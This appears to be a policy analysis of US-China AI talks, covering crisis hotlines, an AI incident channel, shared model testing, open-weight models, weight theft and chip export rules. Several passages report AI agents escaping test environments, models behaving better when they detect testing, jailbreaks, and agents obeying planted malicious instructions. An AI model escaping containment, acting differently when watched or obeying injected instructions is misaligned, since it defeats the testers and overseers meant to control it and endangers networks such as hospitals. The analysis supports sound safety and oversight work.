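The United States and China have had several direct lines, but Chinese officials have not always answered American calls in a crisis. Equipment has rarely been the main problem. The two presidents had a direct line by 1998, yet after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take Clinton's call for a week. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, senior Chinese officials did not take calls from American officials, including the ambassador. China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days.

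The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone line in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused and later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. A few months later it also declined a meeting between the two defence ministers, which Austin called unfortunate (Yamaguchi, 2023, *US defense secretary calls China’s refusal to meet unfortunate*).

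American analysts often blame the Chinese system, in which officers hesitate to speak before the leadership has chosen a position. That probably explains much of the delay in 2001, but the refusal in 2023 was a deliberate protest. Beijing had also cut off military contacts in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore the defence hotline but have used it little since.

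Chinese analysts have their own reason for caution. They have long complained that a hotline encourages American surveillance near China by making it safer. Beijing could similarly object that notifying China of every escaped AI agent would give American companies less reason to keep their agents contained. The objection has some force, but a hospital in Chengdu threatened by an escaped agent would still be better off with a warning.

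Calls on an AI channel are more likely to be answered than calls on the military lines were, because the country whose network is failing needs information that the other may have. But someone in Beijing could still order the duty desk not to reply, as a protest over something else. The two governments should agree in advance to keep the desk running when other talks are suspended, which neither has publicly said it would do.

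### The military memorandum

The two militaries do not appear to have signed their memorandum on crisis communication by early December, although Beijing said in September that they would conclude it "as soon as possible". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post article of 3 December, says progress is still slow because officials in Washington disagree.

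The dispute seems to be about scope. Three sources told the South China Morning Post in November that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed on what the memorandum should cover, according to the Taiwanese news site udn. One said that Beijing appeared ready to finish it but that the Americans disagreed among themselves over how far to take cooperation with China. The usual American complaint is that Beijing doesn't answer when Washington calls.

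The militaries have kept meeting in the meantime. Their working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, in Washington, and discussed additional channels, though the Pentagon announced no new one in its statement, carried by Newsroom America as *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). From 18 to 20 November, officers from both sides met in Shanghai under a 1998 agreement on maritime safety. They reviewed a year of encounters at sea and in the air and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings are much like the annual reviews that American and Soviet officers held, except that Beijing suspended the US-China talks in 2022.

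A Chinese analyst told the South China Morning Post that these groups are too junior to handle a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan and deal only with tactical problems, such as close encounters between aircraft. Another source said the two countries still had no permanent crisis-management system at the level of their leaders, according to the Russian news agency Interfax.

The memorandum and the incident channel could overlap. If the agent in San Francisco had entered a Chinese military hospital or a naval base, Beijing might ask the Pentagon for an explanation while the Treasury was still looking for the company responsible. If the two departments gave even slightly different answers, Beijing would find it harder to believe that the incident was an accident. The duty desks would need a rule for passing such cases to the defence ministries, and the two ministries would need to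 agree which line to use.

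## What could they share or check about their most capable models?

The United States and China could safely tell each other how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they stop a model from escaping during a test. Sharing the test questions or giving the other side access to an unreleased model would be much riskier. Neither government could yet verify a promise to limit AI development, but they could exchange testing practices without verification because neither would be promising to limit its development.

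In the November speech that The Straits Times reported, Bessent asked only for the exchange. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue he described includes no commitment to slow AI development.

### What happens in a pre-release test?

Testers start with a particular harm, such as breaking into a company's network, and decide in advance what result would worry them. They then need a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. They give it tools and a spending limit and try to get the best performance they can. This last step, known as elicitation, can change the result a great deal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that older language models did much better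 on many tasks when users told them to think step by step.

The cheapest tests are sets of questions, which mostly measure knowledge. AISI's simulated company networks test whether a model can apply that knowledge, and trials like the one in Boston test whether the model helps a person. Testers also switch the safeguards back on and try to bypass them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer a request it should refuse.

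A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. It may also escape the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. At the October Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named both problems as subjects for technical exchanges, China Daily reported. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either country.

Containment is probably the best subject to start with. If American advice helps a Chinese laboratory keep an AI agent off the internet, the agent is less likely to attack an American hospital, so the United States benefits even if it gets nothing in return. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and the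 early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

### What can rivals share safely?

Bucknall and colleagues propose four questions for judging any joint work on AI safety:

- Could it make AI more dangerous everywhere?
- Could it help the rival more than it helps one's own side?
- Would it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software?

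They applied these questions to four areas and found that it would be easier for rivals to research verification and write shared protocols than to build shared infrastructure or evaluate models together. They compared risks rather than benefits, and they don't advise against the harder areas.

Bessent's proposal falls between two of these areas. A written testing procedure is a protocol, and it reveals little if it covers only what both sides already know. A joint test of a model's hacking skills is an evaluation and could reveal a great deal. Bucknall and colleagues don't rank the parts of a test, but their four questions suggest the order in this table.

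| What they might share | What the other side could gain | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test procedures and containment methods | Better tests and fewer escapes | Low, if they leave out the best elicitation techniques |
| Overall results | Knowledge of how capable a model is | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Safeguards | Better protection, but also hints for getting round it | Moderate for general designs, high for details |
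| Test questions on biology or hacking | A target to train towards, and a list of what the tester fears | High |
| Access to unreleased models | A chance to copy abilities or find weaknesses | Highest |

Test questions also lose their value once developers have them, because a model can learn the answers. Researchers are developing ways to run the tester's questions on the developer's model inside a secure computing environment, so that neither side sees the other's property. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations. According to NIST, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such methods. The two governments would still have to agree on who builds the environment.

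### Who would do the testing?

CAISI, part of NIST, is the obvious American partner. It is the AI industry's main contact in the US government and tests both American and Chinese models. But Trump's AI Action Plan also requires it to assess "adversary" AI, and American officials use the resulting reports to promote American products.

Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, is an example. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. These are serious findings that a Chinese safety team could use, but the announcement opens with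 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official who already suspects that American talk of safety is a cover for a blockade would see this as evidence.

CAISI's later report is more restrained. The table shows some of the scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
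| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (unpublished test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

Across all its tests, CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's overall scale implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task V4 solves half the time. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models only two months older. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 did well on the public tests that DeepSeek reported and worse on some that DeepSeek left out. CAISI says it chose its tests before knowing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

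China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents the country abroad, but it is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks rather than a testing agency. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, organised voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does the work closest to CAISI's. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biology and self-replication. No model crossed its "red lines", but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had passed a lower warning level in biology and chemistry.

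Chinese companies generally publish less about safety than about performance, but in September 2025 DeepSeek described safety tests of its R1 model in the journal Nature. It rated the model's safety as moderate, similar to that of an older OpenAI model. CAISI published its 94% figure two weeks later. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the testers used different attacks and versions of R1. Specialists from both countries could usefully compare results like these.

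Without sharing any secrets, CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could each run the same published models, such as DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, on the same public test and then explain any difference in their scores. They are unlikely to agree about an unreleased model if they can't agree about one that anyone can download.

Washington can test DeepSeek's models more easily than Beijing can test the strongest American ones, and Beijing may resent this. DeepSeek publishes its models, so CAISI could run V4 on rented chips without asking permission. Chinese testers can't do the same with the strongest American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep them on their own servers and don't offer them in mainland China. Beijing may therefore ask for access in return, which American companies would be very reluctant to give.

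### Can they keep models from terrorists and criminals?

The protocol that Bessent promised in May was meant to ensure that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models", according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). A company that runs its own model can limit access by checking customers and closing suspicious accounts. But most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download them, including non-state actors.

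Nobody can recall an open-weight model. If a developer discovers a month after release that its model can help someone attack a bank, the developer can take down its own copy but not the thousands that others have saved. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and run it without any company seeing what they ask. A government can order a company to restrict access to a closed model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, and access resumed in July. Such an order would not stop people from using weights already on the internet.

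Defenders can use the time before open models catch up to fix flaws that the best closed models have found. CAISI's estimate of eight months is an average over five subjects, and the lag in hacking may be longer. In July CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's new open-weight model. Six days after its launch, they published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

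The gap looks smaller on other measures. In October China Daily quoted Bloomberg Intelligence as putting the top Chinese models only about 3% behind on benchmark scores, compared with 9% in May. This doesn't refute CAISI, because models with similar scores on easy tests can be many months apart on hard ones. But the gap seems to be narrowing, and if a protocol takes two years to negotiate, open models could match the abilities that worried Bessent in May before it is agreed.

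Bessent has also made the protocol harder for Beijing to accept. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that he said Washington would build "US best practices, US values" into AI models and then take them to other countries. Chinese officials are more likely to agree to rules about hacking and pathogens than to rules they have to present at home as American values.

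### The case for open models

In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that China would support open-source models and offer AI as an "international public good", according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. Governments that run open-source models on their own computers can keep their data at home and don't depend on a foreign supplier. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in a longer version of the article in The Business Times, thinks the June order to Anthropic showed how exposed other countries are if they rely on American models to fix flaws in their networks.

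Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack by American agents, the safeguards on the leading closed models prevented it from using them to examine the malicious code. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it ran on its own servers.

Americans would lose from a ban too. The Business Times reports that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90% less than closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. By July they accounted for 58% of the text that American companies processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. OpenRouter is popular with customers looking for low prices, so the share across the whole economy is probably much lower. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encourages open-weight models and leaves decisions about release largely to developers.

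A general ban on publishing weights is therefore neither likely nor desirable. The two governments could instead agree that developers should delay publishing the weights of any model that exceeds an agreed danger level, and offer it through their own servers in the meantime. Chinese companies could accept this, since Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest models closed. The delay would give defenders time to fix software flaws. It would help less with biology, because defenders can't patch people's vulnerability to disease as they can software, so some models might have to stay closed.

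### Why does theft worry both sides?

A closed model's weights are files, so a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards and run the model in private, just as if the company had published it. The thief also gets the model on the day of the theft rather than months later. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American think tank RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the building. Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, requires no break-in but usually produces a weaker copy.

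Washington worries most that China will steal the weights of American models. Beijing has less reason to fear theft of models whose weights Chinese companies publish, but China also has closed commercial models and presumably military ones. Both countries would be in danger if a criminal gang stole the weights of a model like Mythos from either one.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common security standards without revealing how any company protects itself. These might include encryption designed for very large models, or a way for an outsider to confirm that protections are in place without seeing the weights. Countries already write encryption standards together and apply them in private. But Chinese state hackers are among the thieves that American companies are trying to stop, so American officials would share only advice that is already public. The two countries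 could more realistically promise to warn each other if criminals steal a model or offer one for sale. A company would hate to admit the theft, but the warning could reach banks before the thieves attack them.

### What could developers have to do before release?

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so Gilad Abiri wants the talks to turn next to what developers must do before they release a model. He wrote in Caixin that an American idea that has become policy is an obstacle to this.

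China already requires tests before release, but mainly for risks other than weapons and cyberattacks. Its national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them related to political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could pass and still be very capable of hacking. In the United States, California requires large developers to publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. No federal law requires all developers to test for those risks.

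The US and China could each require their own developers to test models for a few agreed dangers with the safeguards off, isolate the tests from the internet, and report the results to their own government. The two governments would need the same shared definitions of risk that Yuyuan Tantian wants for the incident channel.

Open-weight developers would need an extra test, because attackers will remove whatever safeguards they can. OpenAI ran one in August 2025 before it released gpt-oss. It trained a copy of the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this copy stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. The test is expensive, but it is the only test described here that measures what a criminal could do after downloading the model.

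Washington is more likely than Beijing to be the obstacle. Trump has refused to negotiate limits on AI development, so his officials might object to required testing. Parallel laws would be easier to defend than a treaty because neither country would give the other a say over its companies.

### What would it take to verify a limit?

The two countries could go further and agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold above which California law treats a model as a frontier model. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach that limit in 29 days. If the same chips spent those 29 days answering customers' questions instead, the data centre would look much the same from outside.

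Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are, whether the other side had hidden any, and what the chips were calculating. Satellites can help locate the chips because large data centres need conspicuous power and cooling equipment. Tracing sales might reveal hidden ones. What the chips were calculating is the hardest to establish. The chips could keep secure records of their own use, but someone who owns a chip can open it and tamper with it. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues called such methods "nascent" and suggested spot checks of chip shipments as a backup. They also judged that the mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as specified are inadequate for language models.

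On-site inspections are also risky, because an inspector in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems. The two sides could limit this risk by agreeing in advance what inspectors may measure. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory, aircraft carried only certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

Chip monitoring is also politically difficult. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors", after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that they did. Neither government is likely to accept monitoring by the other country's chips as neutral.

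Washington has little interest in limits anyway. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in the capital how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it felt comfortable slowing down, and getting no clear answer. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not the right framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. He preferred standards and guidelines.

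Exchanging testing practices avoids all these difficulties. If a Chinese laboratory describes a better way to isolate an agent, CAISI can try it and see whether it works, whatever the laboratory's motives. Nobody has to count chips or enter a data centre. Beijing could still hide its best methods, but Washington would be no worse off than it is without the exchange.

The two countries could also begin research on verification without agreeing to any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments. The treaty limiting the size of such tests was signed in 1974 but did not come into force until two years after the experiment. An equivalent for AI might be a small data centre in a third country, where engineers from both sides try to evade each other's monitoring equipment.

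## Can the dialogue survive competition over chips and AI models?

The dialogue has survived so far. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced AI chips abroad. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later and discussed AI, and Beijing, though angry, kept the trade truce. But this was an easier test than it looks, because Beijing had little to cancel except the summit, which it was hosting. Officials may not have held a dedicated session on AI since September.

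### The rule of 16 November

Washington has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Many Chinese companies responded by renting time on these chips at data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. This appeared to be legal, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains. An October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention selling that entity computing time. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented chips abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

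Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it calculates with. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, which cites TechCrunch. A frontier-scale training run that 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days would take 750 chips more than ten years. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for research, but a supplier would need a licence to give one of them enough computing power in a single data centre to train a frontier model.

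The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

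The legal basis is open to dispute. The Commerce Department's export bureau says the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. But the bureau previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and it supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies could cite this in court, and Beijing can complain that Washington has reinterpreted a rule that Chinese companies thought they were following.

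China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. The first farm talks under the Board of Trade also went ahead that week. The extension seems to last only until 10 January, however, when other parts of the truce expire. Beijing could then retaliate by letting the suspension lapse.

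### Licensed sales and China's own chips

Washington had loosened its controls on sales in January 2026, when it began reviewing licence applications to sell certain advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions limit a supplier's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register text. Chinese buyers must also prevent unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely.

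The H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under these licences, but they have ordered few. Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, and said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export controls "a failure" that had spurred Chinese competitors, and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years (Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). Neither man is neutral, since Huang wanted to sell more chips and Bessent was defending a policy. Both could be right, because controls can hold Chinese companies back now while giving them a reason to catch up.

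The weak orders reduce what Washington can offer in the dialogue. If China does not want many H200s, permission to buy them will not win much cooperation on safety. The November rule restricts large-scale access to better chips, which Chinese companies evidently do want.

### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese businesswoman and former executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather information about Nvidia and influence its position on chip sales. China rejects the allegation, and no investigation has publicly confirmed it. There is also no public evidence that Jensen Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress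 Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed's business, but said it had not investigated Alice Huang over the alleged intelligence links.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on 23 November, after Trump publicly called for his return. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct, but he also wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Congressional inquiries into the affair and the suspected diversion of chips to China continue, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

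The affair did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. According to Mint, Trump said he had not raised it with Xi, and Bessent said it had not come up in his conversations with the Chinese. The affair had more effect in Washington, where it strengthened calls for tighter controls.

### Accusations of copying

On 8 September, 11 days before Bessent and He began talks in New York, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models on an industrial scale, and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. The agencies alleged that the companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through several channels to get around restrictions (National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model 'distillation'*). Anthropic made similar allegations about seven laboratories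 in China (Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*).

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said developers everywhere, including American companies, use distillation, and it promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, days after Washington threatened sanctions over alleged copying, Beijing had accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026).

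Both sides accept that distillation is a common technique. They disagree about whether the Chinese companies had permission, how much they took and whether the Chinese government knew. Most of the records that could settle this belong to the companies making or facing the accusations. The dispute could easily enter the safety talks, because a copy of a dangerous model may have weaker safeguards than the original. Even if an American negotiator sincerely raised this as a safety problem, a Chinese negotiator could just as sincerely take it as a complaint about intellectual property.

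### How could either side use linkage?

Linkage makes progress on one subject conditional on a concession on another. For example, Beijing could refuse to attend further AI talks until Washington withdraws the November rule. Washington could also offer more chip licences if Beijing delayed the release of the most dangerous open-weight models.

The two governments already bargain over export controls. China imposed its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in December 2024 to retaliate for American chip controls, then suspended it in the truce of November 2025. That same month, after trade talks with China, Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year. The rule had extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on certain US blacklists, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. American officials had refused to bargain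 over technology protection in Geneva in 2024, but the suspension gives He Lifeng good reason to think they now will.

Threatening to stop safety talks currently risks little because the talks have produced so little, but the threat is weak for the same reason. It would be more powerful if the incident channel worked, but carrying it out would then hurt both sides. Beijing, for example, would lose warnings about American agents in its own networks.

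Linkage can also ruin an agreement that both sides want. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate never approved it, although both governments broadly observed its limits for several years. American and Soviet naval officers kept holding talks on near-collisions, which did not require a Senate vote.

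### Separate meetings or the same negotiators?

In May, Sun Chenghao suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings. The two governments have instead assigned AI safety to their trade negotiators. By Sun's reasoning, Bessent is an especially awkward choice because his department helped write the November rule, and Politico reported that he had pushed it through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

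The present arrangement lets He Lifeng complain about the rule directly to one of the people responsible for it, and lets Bessent explain what it covers. If a chip dispute threatens the AI talks, the same two men can look for a compromise without waiting for two bureaucracies to coordinate. But they can also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, and an argument about chips can use up the time set aside for safety, as it did in Geneva.

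The trade talks offer a model for keeping disputes over chips and AI separate from other negotiations. The Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", which Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations infers in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* excludes advanced chips and AI. Farm officials could therefore meet a week after the chip rule without having to discuss it.

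Separate meetings alone would not protect the dialogue, however. The two countries' climate talks had their own negotiators, but Beijing suspended the talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Sun's proposal would keep chips from dominating an AI session, but only the two presidents can prevent the session from being cancelled over an outside dispute. The best arrangement is probably for technical staff to meet without the trade teams while Bessent and He stay available to rescue the talks.

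### Why do American critics distrust the talks?

American critics worry that officials will delay controls on China to protect the talks. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how Beijing might agree to meet American officials only if Washington put off arms sales to Taiwan. The same tactic could work with chip controls.

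The November rule is good evidence against this fear, because Washington released it three days before a summit. It was due to take effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. On the other hand, the Trump administration had dropped Biden's unenforced rule on AI chip exports about 18 months earlier without replacing it. It's hard to tell how much of that delay was due to diplomacy and how much to disagreement inside the government. WilmerHale thinks the rule's unusual authorship reveals such disagreement.

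A second worry is that anything American experts say about testing models could help the Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of copying them. This is a strong argument against sharing test questions or unreleased models, but a much weaker one against sharing containment methods.

Harding also thinks China has a poor record of keeping its word. He finds its call for both sides to "honor our words" ironic, given Chinese industrial espionage and the smuggling of American chips, and wants Washington to test China's commitments. The fate of the 2015 promise on commercial hacking supports him. But some promises do little harm if broken. If Beijing sent no incident notices, for example, Washington could stop sending them too and be roughly where it is now.

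In some cases a government gains by acting even if the other does nothing in return. Suppose an American AI agent escapes into a Chinese power company's network. Washington has a selfish reason to warn Beijing, because China might otherwise retaliate against the United States. This reasoning applies to much of what the two governments have proposed, but not to limits on weapons or on training large models, where a government could gain an advantage by cheating. Even McGuire, who doubts China's commitments, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, VOA reported.

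### Why do Chinese critics distrust the talks?

Chinese critics suspect that Washington wants rules that would keep China behind. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province quoted by Asia Times, argued in July that the United States was using the talks to push global AI regulations that would lock other countries into "permanent disadvantage". He expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no compromise on export controls. A July commentary in Global Times argued that Washington no longer expected to knock China out and was trying to keep its advantage as long as possible.

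Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that American advice is in China's interest, given how American officials talk about the competition. Bessent said in May that Washington could hold talks because it was ahead. On the day of the distillation advisory he said, "The Chinese distil our models, and they can never get ahead of us." Trump said in July that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win".

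The best reply to the critics is that the September texts do not limit what China may build. Reporting an escaped agent would not slow a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing could also ask Washington about American agents. The critics would have a much stronger case against an agreement that capped the size of new models or the number of chips, because such a cap could preserve the American lead.

Chen also predicted that Washington's containment policy would become more obvious after the midterm elections in early November. The chip rule came out less than two weeks after the vote, which fits his prediction, but the Nvidia affair explains the timing at least as well. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the rule was rather hasty and reflected domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. If Chen Hong is right, the rule was more a result of American infighting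 than part of a plan to use the talks as cover.

### What did analysts expect before Shenzhen?

The forecasts in this table date from before the November meeting. VOA and Asia Times reported them, as did AFP in articles published by The Straits Times and TAG24.

| Analyst | Expectation | What had happened by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chris McGuire | September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows | A spoken understanding on military AI, but no new joint text on AI |
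| Kyle Chan | No grand bargain or arms control treaty | Neither |
| Sam Bresnick, Georgetown University | A conversation about how each country sees the risks | The presidents discussed AI, but no record of an expert session is public |
| Melanie Sisson | No major breakthrough, though a modest agreement could be a foundation | The Shenzhen understanding, which Beijing has not confirmed |
| Sun Chenghao, in May | Broader topics than in 2024, such as AI's effect on youth employment | The written aims mention only risks and benefits |
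| Dylan Loh, Nanyang Technological University | The Nvidia scandal would not dominate the agenda | Trump and Bessent said they had not discussed it with the Chinese |
| Chen Xia, in July | Weak clauses and no compromise on chips | Three sentences on AI in September, then a stricter chip rule |

McGuire and Sisson both expected modest results, but McGuire thought the two countries might already be near the limit of what they can agree on, while Sisson thought a small agreement could support larger ones. The difference depends partly on the American lead in AI. McGuire argued that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Chan thought the lead helps, because Trump's confidence in it gives him room to approve talks. Both can be true, in which case further improvement in Chinese models might make Trump less willing to talk just as Beijing becomes more confident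 that it can do without an agreement.

The Shenzhen understanding is too uncertain to show whether Sisson or McGuire is right. Sisson will look right if Beijing confirms it and officials define "major", but if it remains a remark in Bessent's television interview, McGuire's ceiling will look about right.

### What have they said since?

In a Bloomberg report on Xi's response to the chip rule, published by The Straits Times, analysts who spoke after the summit mostly forecast whether the trade truce would last. The truce matters to the AI dialogue because the trade teams run the dialogue.

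Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips went further. Brian Wong of Hong Kong University also expected Beijing to be patient for now, but thought it could later pressure American companies in China through regulation and market access.

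They disagreed more about Huang's return. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called it "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports. He thought Beijing might have announced the minerals extension early to send Trump a message. Zhao denied that Beijing was rewarding the reinstatement. Bloomberg found no evidence that the two events were connected.

The truce could still fail. An American investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity, which the US Trade Representative expects to finish by the end of the year, could bring new tariffs. The 90-day period for data centres to get licences should end in mid-February, when Beijing will have a better idea of how strictly Washington means to enforce the rule.

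### Will domestic politics keep the talks going?

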